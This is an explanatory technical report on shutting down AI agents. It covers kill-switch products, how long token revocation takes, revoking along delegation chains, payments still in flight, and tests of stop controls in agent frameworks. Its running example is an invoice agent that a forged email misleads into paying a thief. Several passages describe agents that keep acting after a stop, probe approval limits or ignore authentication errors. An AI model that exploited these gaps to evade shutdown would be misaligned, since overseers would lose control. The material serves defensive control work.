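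Redirection is harder to rely on when the company doesn't know which of Check Point's two threats it faces. A forged email and an honest mistake can both lead the invoice agent to propose the same change of account number. Feedback can also help a thief. If the gateway replies that payments above $10,000 need approval, the misled agent may try $9,900, so the reply should propose a safe next step without revealing the limit. The company could redirect the invoice agent after an isolated refusal, such as one for a payment without an order number, and suspend it if the refusals continue.

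Buyers should also check whether a product can redirect agents at all. In December 2026, Check Point announced an integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for building and running agents. According to IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), Check Point supplies the detection results and Amazon's software then allows or denies the action. The announcement doesn't mention offering the agent an alternative.

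### What products sold as kill switches do

Vendors use "kill switch" for products that stop different things. Okta explains its switch on a support page, and CrowdStrike announced its own in November 2026. JetStream Security announced its switch in *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* (2026). MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* and ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) are technical documentation. TechRadar's news report *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions Trust3 AI's switch.

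| Product | Who or what starts the stop | What it cuts off | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | An administrator, by disabling three separate components | New tokens | Existing tokens work until they expire, unless someone revokes them |
| CrowdStrike, November 2026 | An administrator | The agent's access to its model, through a gateway | Termination on the agent's own machine was still to come |
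| JetStream Security, July 2026 | A person, on demand | One agent's entitlements | Each agent must have its own entitlements |
| MuleSoft | A person, after software flags the agent | The agent's access to models through MuleSoft's proxies | It works only at proxies where the company has installed the policy |
| ServiceNow, June 2026 | A daily automatic check | The condition that starts the agent | It only sends warnings by default |
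| Trust3 AI | A person, or a security score below a set threshold | The agent | A wrong score can cause a false stop |

Okta, CrowdStrike, JetStream and MuleSoft all leave the decision to a person, who may not be available at night. Okta said it planned to add automatic triggers, and in the meantime advised customers to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for a manual response. A company that wants an automatic stop should therefore ask whether its own software can operate the vendor's switch.

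ServiceNow's automatic switch is meant to prevent wasted spending. By default, it looks for a start condition that fires five times in a day on each of at least 25 records. If the company has turned on enforcement, the switch disables the condition after the third consecutive day. That delay may be short enough to limit a bill, but it is far too long to prevent theft, because an agent making 5 writes a second could make about 1.3 million in three days.

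In its announcement, CrowdStrike says its kill switch terminates an agent "where it runs", but also that the switch works first at the gateway and "soon" on the machine itself. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch can block an agent's access to its models, while controls for machines, cloud systems and identities were still in development. As with a model-level shutdown, the invoice agent's queued payments would still go out. CrowdStrike says a separate product, Continuous Identity for AI Agents, revokes an agent's access when its monitoring software detects misuse. A customer who wants an automatic stop may need that product instead of the kill switch.

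Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch* (2026) covers more degrees of response than most, including cutting off tools, suspending a session, isolating the agent and taking it offline. According to Shah's *The Agentic Kill Switch* (2026), a person still controls the kill switch. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews, in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

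Even a correct and immediate decision to stop an agent may not take effect at once. If an agent obtained a one-hour token a minute before an Okta administrator disabled the agent, and nobody revoked the token, the token would remain valid for another 59 minutes. At its full speed of 300 writes a minute, the agent could make 17,700 writes in that time.

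## Revoking an agent's access quickly enough

Disabling an agent and refusing its calls are separate steps, and different systems carry them out. That is why the agent in the Okta example could keep writing after an administrator had disabled it. A company that relies on an automatic stop needs to know how long each step takes.

### From the trigger to the first refused call

Suppose the supplier database accepts tokens that the company's identity service issues for an hour at a time. The invoice agent's harness sends an access token with every call. When that token runs out, the harness exchanges a longer-lived credential, the refresh token, for a new one. Suppose also that the gateway only counts the agent's calls and doesn't block them. At two in the morning a forged email misleads the agent, and the stop goes like this:

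1. **The rule fires.** Two seconds after the first false change, the gateway reports too many changes to bank details.
2. **Software gives the order.** A tenth of a second later, it has found the agent in the register and told the identity service to disable it.
3. **The identity service disables the agent.** It now rejects any attempt by the agent to sign in.
4. **The refresh token dies.** The harness can no longer exchange it for a new access token.
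5. **The database learns of the change.** The identity service may send it a message, or the database may ask. If neither happens, the access token works until it runs out.
6. **The database refuses the agent's next call.**

The first four steps can be over in three seconds, while the fifth can take from a fraction of a second to an hour. The fourth step is easy to forget, but if the software cancelled only the access token, the harness would use the refresh token to get another almost immediately.

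Most services that issue such tokens follow OAuth, a family of standards for giving software limited access to an account. OAuth has included a procedure for cancelling tokens since 2013. According to the standard, a cancellation may reach some servers later than others, as Liu, Yu and Zhang note in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026). Whether a token stops working at once depends on how the service that receives it communicates with the issuer.

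### Why a revoked token can still work

An access token is often a short signed text that lists the agent, its permissions and an expiry time. The database keeps a copy of the identity service's public key, so it can check the signature without contacting anyone. If the signature is correct and the token hasn't expired, the database accepts the call. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that these checks establish that the issuer created the credential and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the issuer has since revoked it. Similarly, a bus driver can see that a printed season ticket is genuine and in date, but not that the bus company cancelled it this morning.

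Services check tokens locally because this is fast and works even when the identity service is down. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a basic trade-off in which looking up a token's status makes revocation easier but adds a network request to every transaction. Local checking also makes it harder to revoke the certificates that a hosting platform issues to an agent.

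Revocation is harder when the token works at another organisation. According to South, OAuth suits agents that use tools inside one company but may fall short when an agent crosses between companies. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, explains that each organisation validates credentials separately, so none benefits when another discovers a theft. He cites the breach of Salesloft Drift, an AI chat agent, in which stolen OAuth tokens exposed more than 700 companies in 10 days. The invoice agent's bank and mail provider are also separate organisations.

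### The time budget

The damage a misled agent can do before a stop takes effect depends on its speed and on three delays. Detection is the time until a trigger fires, decision is the time until someone or something orders the stop, and propagation is the time until every service refuses the agent's calls:

writes after the breach = write rate × (detection + decision + propagation)

At 5 writes a second and with 2 seconds to detect the problem, the invoice agent could make this many writes:

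| Decision | Propagation | Calculation | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 0.1 seconds | Message to the database, 5 seconds | 5 × 7.1 | About 36 |
| By a person, 10 minutes | Message to the database, 5 seconds | 5 × 607 | About 3,035 |
| Automatic, 0.1 seconds | One-hour token, checked locally | 5 × 3,602.1 | About 18,010 |

If the misled agent loses $5,000 a minute at full speed, the three cases cost about $600, $51,000 and $300,000.

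The longest delay accounts for most of the writes. Cutting the message time from 5 seconds to 1 would prevent 20 writes, which is more than half of the total in the first case and less than 1% in the second. A company whose employees approve every stop should therefore shorten the ten-minute wait for approval before it buys a faster messaging system. Ten of the writes happen during detection, before revocation begins, so only a check before each call can prevent them.

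The last row is a worst case, in which the agent has just obtained a new token when the order arrives. If the token is halfway through its hour, the total falls to about 9,010. A faster decision makes no difference if the agent obtained its token just as the breach began, because the token expires at the same time whether software orders the stop after two seconds or a person orders it after ten minutes. A company that pays for automatic triggers but keeps one-hour tokens may get very little for its money.

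*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that a delay in revoking access that companies have tolerated for years in systems designed for people becomes dangerous when agents use those systems. If a credential takes a minute to expire, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests in that time, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000.

### Comparing the remedies

The table below compares five ways to shorten the propagation delay. It assumes that messages take 5 seconds to arrive and that renewal signals go out every 10 seconds. The last column uses the same automatic decision and 2-second detection as before.

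| Remedy | Longest delay | Load | If the connection fails | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | One renewal per agent every few minutes | Working agents lose access within 5 minutes | About 1,510 |
| A query on every call | Almost none | One query per call | The service must refuse every call or accept calls unchecked | About 10 |
| Pushed events | 5 seconds | One message per service for each stop | The service accepts the token until it expires | About 36 |
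| Refusal at a gateway | Almost none, with one gateway | Every call takes an extra step | A gateway that misses the order goes on allowing calls | About 10 |
| Credentials that need a renewal signal | 40 seconds | One small message per agent every 10 seconds | Working agents lose access within 40 seconds | About 210 |

Short token lifetimes are the easiest to introduce because the services don't have to change. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a design in which tokens last 5 minutes by default. An agent with a longer task can renew its token a limited number of times. The design also lets a company revoke a single token or all the tokens for an agent, a task or a delegation chain. The invoice agent can still make 1,500 writes in five minutes.

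Querying the identity service on every call, known in OAuth as introspection, removes nearly all of the delay. But the identity service must then answer 5 queries a second for the invoice agent alone, and every call depends on it being available. Storing each answer for a few seconds reduces the load. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports a test of this approach using a broker, a checkpoint that runs approved actions for an agent. The broker fetched revocation data every 5 seconds and stored it for 5 seconds. Revocations took effect in 2.6 seconds on average and at most 5.2 seconds, long enough for the invoice agent to make 26 writes. In 1,000 tests in which the broker lost contact with the revocation service, it refused all requests once its stored data had expired.

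*Provable Authority* proposes setting a maximum age for each piece of evidence according to the risk of the transaction. For example, the supplier database could check with the identity service before it changes an account number, but use a five-minute-old result when the agent only reads an address.

With pushed events, the identity service notifies other services of a revocation as soon as it happens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework specifies how one system sends security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines the events, such as the end of a session. A service can receive each event directly or collect waiting events at intervals. In one of Liu, Yu and Zhang's tests, a gateway that relied on collection kept allowing the agent's calls until its receiver collected the event, then refused all 225 calls after that.

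Revocation messages can get lost. Liu, Yu and Zhang compared simplified models of several remedies on 1,000 simulated gateways, where events pushed over the main route alone reached only 80% of the gateways. Adding an independent second route reached all of them with about 8 messages per gateway, and each gateway accepted fewer than one forbidden call on average. If the gateways instead read a shared log every 10 seconds, they needed only 6 messages each but accepted about 51 forbidden calls. A query on every call took 600 messages per gateway, and if the gateways refused every call they couldn't check, a fifth of legitimate work also stopped.

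The second route was not always worth the extra messages. When the main route failed for half of the gateways, the method needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the study's preset limit of 8.1. Either number is trivial for one invoice agent. A less demanding safeguard is to combine pushed events with five-minute tokens. Stopping the agent then usually takes 5 seconds, or 5 minutes instead of an hour if a message is lost.

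A gateway can refuse an agent's next call, because the kill order doesn't have to reach the bank or the database. AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft specification for controlling agents, requires a gateway to reject even calls that it has received but not yet carried out. Kill orders must go ahead of all ordinary requests, so that a busy agent can't delay its own stop by filling the queue. AEGIS gives an order at most 60 seconds to reach every checkpoint, which is a long time for an agent as fast as the invoice agent.

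More usefully, the draft requires each implementer to publish its maximum propagation time and provide a way to measure it. The company should ask its bank and mail provider for the same figure. The bank's answer matters most, because the payment key may have no expiry date. The company can also keep the payment key in the gateway instead of the harness, so that the agent cannot pay anyone without going through the gateway, even if the bank is slow to revoke the key.

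### Credentials that need a regular renewal signal

An ordinary credential works until somebody cancels it or it expires. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes credentials for sub-agents that work only while the agent in charge keeps sending a signed signal, or heartbeat, every 10 seconds. Each sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it contacts a service. The service checks the signature and the heartbeat's age with a stored key and its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact anyone. If the heartbeats stop, every credential that depends on them stops working once the last heartbeat is too old, even if a network failure blocks any order to revoke them.

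If a service accepts signals up to 30 seconds old, a sub-agent can keep working for at most

30 seconds + 10 seconds + the difference between the clocks.

The longest delay Deochake measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds. He also compared the method, set to a 20-second limit, with ordinary tokens. In each test, he shut down the agent in charge while five language-model worker agents were making tool calls. With one-hour tokens, the workers made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds he counted, and could have continued for almost an hour. With renewal signals, they made another 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The workers made calls at about the same rate in both tests, so the difference in the number of calls came entirely from how long their credentials lasted.

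In another test, Deochake instructed a worker to ignore all authentication errors and keep going. The worker obeyed, but the service refused all 10 of its attempts. When the only protection was safety filters around the model, the worker made 20 calls after the stop. This supports keeping the kill switch out of the agent's reach, although it was a single scenario.

Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which is the ratio of one hour to 40 seconds. The comparison is fair only for one-hour tokens that services check locally. Five-minute certificates would reduce the advantage to 7.5 times. A query on every call is faster than renewal signals as long as the network works. Deochake works for SentinelOne, a security company, and tested the method in a laboratory.

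The method can also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. In a simulation that lost 10% of the signals, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. At 10,000 writes a day, the invoice agent would have about 15 refused. Sending each signal by two routes reduced the rate to 0.01%, or about one write a day. But if no signals arrive for 40 seconds, every sub-agent stops.

Services also need accurate clocks. If a service's clock is 30 seconds behind, a stopped agent could keep its access for 70 seconds. If the clock is further behind, the guarantee no longer holds. A clock that is ahead makes fresh signals look old, so the service refuses working agents.

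For the invoice agent, the company's own control software should send the signal. If the agent's harness sent it, a hosting platform that automatically restarts dead processes could restart the signal and restore the sub-agent's access. The signing key needs strong protection, because a thief who had it could produce valid signals until the company told every service to stop trusting the key. The bank is unlikely to check for such signals, so this remedy mainly suits systems that the company runs itself.

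### Limiting the number of writes instead of the time

Parakhin proposes a credential that expires after a fixed number of operations. An agent with a 50-write credential must request a new one after its 50th write, and the identity service refuses if it has disabled the agent. The agent can therefore make at most 50 writes with that credential after the order to revoke its access, however fast it works.

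In a simulation, an agent performed 100 operations per unit of time, and the identity service revoked its credential at the start. With a credential that lasted 60 units, the agent performed 6,000 forbidden operations. A pushed event that took 5 units to arrive reduced this to 500, and a credential limited to 50 operations reduced it to 50. The first two totals are the rate multiplied by the delay, while the third is the limit itself and would be the same at any rate. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic of Parakhin, who works for Okta, but doesn't show how a real system would perform.

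Slow agents gain much less. In a second scenario, where agents in a bank acted only about once every two units of time, pushed events allowed 14.9 forbidden operations on average, and credentials limited to 60 operations allowed 32.3.

With a credential limited to 50 writes, the invoice agent would renew every 10 seconds at full speed and about every 7 minutes at its ordinary pace. After a breach, it could make about 60 writes, including those made during detection, compared with 1,510 with a five-minute token. A smaller limit requires more frequent renewals. Parakhin estimates that 2% of operations need a renewal with a limit of 50, and 10% with a limit of 10.

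Parakhin concedes that the cap limits the number of operations, not the harm they do, so an attacker could choose the most damaging ones. The invoice agent would still need its daily spending cap. Something also has to count the writes. If the harness counts them, a fault in the harness removes the limit. If each service counts separately, the agent can make 50 writes at every service that accepts the credential.

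### Revocation along a delegation chain

The stop described so far applies to one agent with its own credentials. But the invoice agent has passed some of its permissions to a sub-agent, bank-check-01. Suppose a procurement agent also uses bank-check-01, which sends foreign accounts to an agent at a credit-checking firm. The company then withdraws the permissions the invoice agent gave bank-check-01.

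Software could cut the whole branch, which would stop bank-check-01 and everything below it. That would also halt the procurement agent's checks, although nobody withdrew its permission to use bank-check-01. Software could instead cut only the agents in the company's own directory. If the procurement agent didn't exist, the credit firm's agent should lose its access along with bank-check-01, but it would keep running because the company's directory doesn't list it.

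Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, describe a method that avoids both mistakes. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a trusted starting point. If *G* is the network of delegations, *e* is the delegation that the company withdraws, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that such a chain connects, then the agents to stop are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

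where the backslash means "without". In practice, software lists every agent with valid authority, deletes the withdrawn delegation and makes the list again. It stops the agents that were on the first list but are missing from the second. In the example, that gives:

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents to stop |
|---|---|
| From the invoice agent to bank-check-01 | None, since the procurement agent still authorises it |
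| From the procurement agent to bank-check-01 | None, since the invoice agent still authorises it |
| Both | bank-check-01 and the credit firm's agent |

The last row shows why software shouldn't process several withdrawals separately and combine the results. No single withdrawal stops either agent, so the combined results would leave both running. In almost 40,000 sets of withdrawals on random networks, this method missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. Companies are likely to withdraw several delegations at once during an incident.

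Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the method on workflows that they ran in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They used 25 combinations of workflow and input, and ran each one 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received permission from more than one other agent. They then withdrew single delegations 1,960 times and compared three methods:

| Method | Stopped exactly the right agents | Main error |
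|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None |
| Cut the whole branch | 35.7% | Stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where another delegation still authorised it |
| Cut only within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the right answer included another organisation |

VERA's perfect score means less than it seems to, because the authors used VERA's own rule to define the right answer. The test shows that the software applies the rule correctly and measures how far the two simpler methods depart from it. The authors also designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often companies would run into these errors.

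For the method to work across organisations, each company has to sign the delegations it gives and accepts. The credit firm then doesn't need to ask a central service which agents must stop. The authors' software rejected all 500 attempts to revoke with an unauthorised signature and all 260 attempts to hide a delegation. In a network of 2,000 agents, it found the agents to stop in about 2 milliseconds and checked the signed evidence in about half a second. That check happens once per revocation, so it doesn't slow down ordinary calls.

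Another approach is to make every token refer to the token it came from. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes services that follow these references back to the original token and reject the call if any token in the chain is invalid. Revocation works at any level, but each extra level adds delay to every call.

VERA assumes that a single valid delegation is enough. If the company's rules require two agents to authorise a change of bank details, losing either agent's delegation should stop bank-check-01. VERA also assumes that bank-check-01 itself is trustworthy. If the forged email reached bank-check-01 through the invoice agent, the company should suspend both agents, even if the procurement agent's permission is still valid. The company already planned to do this when the invoice agent changes too many bank details.

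Some sub-agents may also be offline when the order goes out. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an offline agent can return with a stored permission that still looks valid, even though the company has revoked the permission it came from. Zhu and Wang want the checkpoint to examine the agent's whole line of descent when it next acts. The company's gateway therefore has to keep a record of each revocation for at least as long as any permission derived from the revoked one could last.

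### Why a delivered message does not prove that the agent has stopped

Confirmation that a revocation message was received doesn't mean that anything has changed at the gateways. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this on 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways between an agent's calls and two services that stored files and database records. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to pass it on to four of the gateways.

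The authors then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still got the revocation, stored it and replied that it had accepted it. But the revocation did not reach the gateways, which allowed all 112 calls they received, and each call created a file or a database record. The other four gateways refused all 113 of their calls. After the authors restored the connection, all eight gateways refused every call.

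They repeated the test 30 times on each of two sets of machines and got the same result every time. A smaller test with a different policy engine also gave the same result. The failure rate of 49.8% follows from how they divided the calls between the gateways, so it doesn't show how often such a fault occurs in practice. They also tested only one fault, in one cloud region, with gateways they had built themselves.

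Liu, Yu and Zhang separate a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The identity service has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The message is in the queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent's calls and sent a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden change has taken effect during a set period |

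They argue for checking the last two stages by comparing two revocations that look identical up to C3. In one, every gateway then refuses the agent. In the other, one gateway never gets the message and allows a payment. Software that has only the evidence up to C3 must give the same answer in both cases, so it will sometimes report a stop that hasn't happened.

Gateway receipts help, but they aren't sufficient either. In a test of eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation, software that relied on C3 wrongly reported completion in the other seven. Software that relied on C4 was wrong in five, for instance because a call had taken effect before the last receipt arrived. Checking all the stages produced no errors, though the same researchers wrote both the cases and the checking software.

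They also tried the fault on a working agent, which could react to refusals and change its plans. The agent used gpt-4.1-mini and ran each of ten tasks twice with a normal revocation and twice with the fault. After the normal revocations, it made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, which led to 145 changes to files and databases. The agent completed very few of its tasks, so a more capable one might behave differently. Still, the test shows that an agent can keep making changes after the identity server has recorded successful delivery.

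Current standards cover only part of this gap. Global Token Revocation, a draft OAuth standard, distinguishes between accepting a revocation request and completing the revocation, and lets the issuer send a notice of completion. According to Liu, Yu and Zhang, that notice concerns the issuer's own tokens and doesn't require evidence from gateways.

For the invoice agent, the stop software can take the list of gateways from the register and wait for a receipt from each one. If a receipt is missing after 5 seconds, the software can isolate the agent's container. It should then search the supplier database's own log for changes the agent made after the order to stop, because a write that bypassed the gateway would appear only there. It should check the bank's records in the same way, although revoking tokens won't stop payments that the bank accepted before the order.

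## Stopping work that is already under way

Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already handed to another system. Suppose an invoice agent is tricked into queuing a $9,000 payment to a thief's account at 5:40 p.m. Ten minutes later, a rule triggers a shutdown in which software ends the agent's process and the bank cancels its payment key. At 6 p.m. the bank still sends the $9,000 in its evening batch, because it checked the key when it accepted the payment and has no reason to check it again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the general problem that a token can authorise a service to prepare an operation, which the service may later complete without checking the token.

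### Where unfinished work can wait

The bank's batch is only one place where the invoice agent's work can outlast the agent:

| Work in flight | Example | Why it survives the stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued message | A payment request in the company's own message queue | Another program reads the queue and uses its own credentials | Holding the queue |
| Scheduled job | Tonight's run of approved invoices | The scheduler starts a new process | Disabling the schedule |
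| Sub-agent's task | bank-check-01 is halfway through a list of 40 account numbers | It has its own process and credentials | Refusing its calls |
| Reservation | The bank has set aside foreign currency and is waiting for confirmation | The bank keeps the reservation under its own reference | Cancelling it or letting it expire |
| Accepted call | The $9,000 payment in the evening batch | The bank no longer checks the key | Withdrawing it before the batch leaves |

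Information the agent has saved can also cause harm later. *Safe AI Evaluation* lists saved instructions, shared memory and changed configurations that may affect other agents after a run ends. If the invoice agent wrote the thief's account number into notes that the procurement agent reads, the procurement agent might use the number next week with valid credentials, so the stop has to cover the notes as well.

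To find all this work, the company needs records that the agent cannot edit. If the records are incomplete, the company may have to stop unrelated tasks too, because it can't tell which tasks the agent started.

The average amount of work in flight is the rate at which the agent creates work multiplied by the time each piece takes to take effect. If the supplier database saves a change in 0.1 seconds, an agent making 5 changes a second has half a change in flight on average. Payments that wait hours for a batch pile up. If a misled agent queues 36 payments before it loses access, all 36 may still be at the bank, where the company can withdraw them. If the bank sends payments instantly, it has probably sent nearly all of them by then.

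### Why cancelling a task is only a request

Agents often call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and give tasks to other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A). Both protocols include a way to cancel a task, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) describes cancellation as optional. To cancel a request, the program that made it sends a one-way message called a notification. An earlier version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), used "should" rather than "must" for the receiver's duty to stop processing, which in technical standards allows exceptions.

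The notification can also arrive before the request it is meant to cancel. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit, this can happen because a cancellation sent over the web travels on its own connection. The receiver may then ignore the cancellation because it doesn't recognise the request's number, but the calling program still gets a "cancelled" error. The invoice agent's harness could therefore record a payment as cancelled just before the payment tool receives the request and carries it out.

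A2A cancellation has similar gaps. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for Google's version of the cancel command, says callers should expect no more updates about the task "if supported". The other agent may still be acting after updates stop, and the company has less information about what it is doing. A copy of the A2A specification published by General Intelligence Systems includes an error for tasks whose current state prevents cancellation.

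Zhu and Wang consider this design reasonable, since a remote service may already have done something irreversible when the cancellation arrives. What a cancellation can achieve depends on how far the task has progressed. If bank-check-01 has only proposed a task to the credit firm's agent, that agent can discard it. After accepting the task, the agent may have put messages in a queue, and during the work it may have passed permissions to another agent. Near the end, the final change may happen before the cancellation can stop it. The company should therefore send the cancellation but treat the reply only as evidence that the request arrived.

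### Testing the stop controls of six frameworks

Many companies build their harnesses with an agent framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls and provides controls for pausing, cancelling and limiting them. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls do what an operator would expect. He set four conditions:

1. Nothing that needs approval happens while the agent is paused for a decision.
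2. A rejected action never happens.
3. An action happens at most once, even if the agent pauses and resumes.
4. Nothing takes effect after the framework has reported that a run was cancelled or timed out.

Khan tested them without a language model, because the framework's own scheduling determines whether a pause or a cancellation works. He replaced the agent's tools with small functions that each added a line to a log when they "acted". For every test, he decided in advance which log entry would count as a failure. He repeated the tests in at least three separate environments and got the same results each time:

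| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats after resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
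| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | The action finishes, and only then does the timeout appear |

The approval failure is the most serious. Suppose the invoice agent, in a single step, asks a clerk to approve a new account number and queues a payment to that account. The framework pauses the branch that is waiting for the clerk but lets the other continue, so the payment is already at the bank when the clerk rejects the number. In Khan's tests, the framework finished the whole step before anyone could answer, so a faster clerk would not have helped. All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action failed in this way. CrewAI asks for a review only after the tool has run.

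To find out when this happens, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. Each had three to eight parts, including one approval request and up to three actions. All 577 actions that were due in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A developer can therefore keep a payment from running during the pause by making it depend on the approval. This is harder when the model decides which tools to call together.

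Whether cancellation worked depended on how the developer wrote the tool. Python programs can run a tool as a coroutine, which regularly returns control to the framework, or on a separate worker thread, which the framework can't interrupt. In all five Python frameworks, an action on a worker thread still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same action written as a coroutine stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tried it. In LangGraph.js, a JavaScript framework, even an action written in the style of a coroutine took effect after the cancellation. An operator who presses "cancel" usually can't see which kind of tool is running.

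The frameworks varied more in how they handled timeouts. Some have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program, and the action still took effect after the limit had passed. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer at least learns of the problem before the agent runs.

Both versions of LangGraph repeated actions after a pause because they restart the interrupted step from the beginning. If the invoice agent queues a payment and then asks for approval in the same step, it queues the payment again when the clerk answers. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The three frameworks that did not repeat actions save the results of completed work and reuse them.

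### How often a model causes the approval failure

These tests show what the frameworks allow, but the approval failure happens only if a model also requests several actions at once. Khan gave several models ten tasks of his own and counted how often they requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

He then chose three tasks that tended to produce this combination and connected four models to a LangGraph workflow. The workflow had an approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one. Out of 1,200 runs, 215 carried out the action during the pause:

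| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The action took effect every time a model requested the combination. Khan acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the workflow's layout, so the informative figure is how often the models made the request. GPT-4o gave similar results in two other frameworks, with 121 failures in 300 runs in LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 in LangGraph.js.

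Khan selected tasks that provoke this problem, so the 18% overall rate does not estimate how often companies will have it. He also tested GPT-4o and a Claude model on customer-service tasks written by other researchers. In those tests, 71 of the models' batches of tool calls contained a consequential action, and none of those 71 also contained a harmless lookup, but 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained several writes. On five tasks that naturally involved two separate actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs.

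An instruction to update a supplier's account number and pay the overdue invoice has the same structure. The company could test this instruction on a copy of the invoice agent that runs its current model, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may behave differently.

Khan found 13 public bug reports that give some evidence of these failures outside his tests, including one about a LlamaIndex task that ran to completion after someone had cancelled it. Five describe frameworks that mishandled simultaneous approval requests, but none describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding whether to approve it. An operator might not notice such a case, or might blame the tool.

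### What a workflow engine fixes

A company might try to avoid these problems by running its agents on Temporal, a workflow engine that records every completed step so a long process can resume after a crash. Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal.

Temporal solved the problem of repeated actions. When Khan shut down the program running a workflow and forced a new one to replay the workflow's history, Temporal read the recorded result instead of performing the action again.

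The other problems remained. A parallel action ran while the workflow was waiting for approval, although Temporal never suggests in its documentation that waiting on one branch pauses the others. An action also took effect after its time limit had passed. Cancellation worked only if the tool regularly reported back to Temporal, because a running tool receives cancellation requests in response to those reports. A payment tool that waits 30 seconds for the bank without reporting back would complete the payment even if someone had cancelled it.

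### A gate for every action

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that each tool must ask for permission immediately before it acts. The tool sends the number of the agent's run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released the same action in that run, it refuses.
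3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

A tool on a worker thread can keep calculating after a cancellation, but the first check blocks its payment. SoundGate holds only the action that needs approval, so the agent can continue reading invoices. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause. SoundGate also held the parallel action when he connected it to Temporal.

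SoundGate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 customer-service conversations with it and 20 without it, approving every write immediately. SoundGate released all 20 writes it received, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each and at most 3.3 milliseconds. At its full speed of 5 writes a second, the invoice agent would wait about 6 milliseconds in every second. For its decisions to survive a crash, SoundGate has to save them to disk before it responds, which took about 10 milliseconds per action in another test. That longer delay would still be acceptable for an agent that pays invoices.

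The repair works only if every action passes through the gate. If the invoice agent has a refund tool that nobody connected to SoundGate, cancelling the run does not stop refunds. Finding every such tool in a large program may take much longer than adding the 22 lines of Python that connect one. Khan suggests having the operating system block all network traffic from the agent's tools except to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error on first use instead of bypassing the gate unnoticed. In his tests, this worked with all five Python frameworks. Tools that act by writing to shared files need further restrictions.

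Each payment must have its own key, and every retry of that payment must reuse it. If the harness creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate won't detect a duplicate. If two invoices share a key, it won't pay the second. A key that combines the supplier's number with the invoice number would probably work.

SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released, such as an approved payment waiting for the bank's response. In a two-stage payment, if a clerk approves the reservation of funds but rejects the payment itself, the reservation stays in place until someone cancels it.

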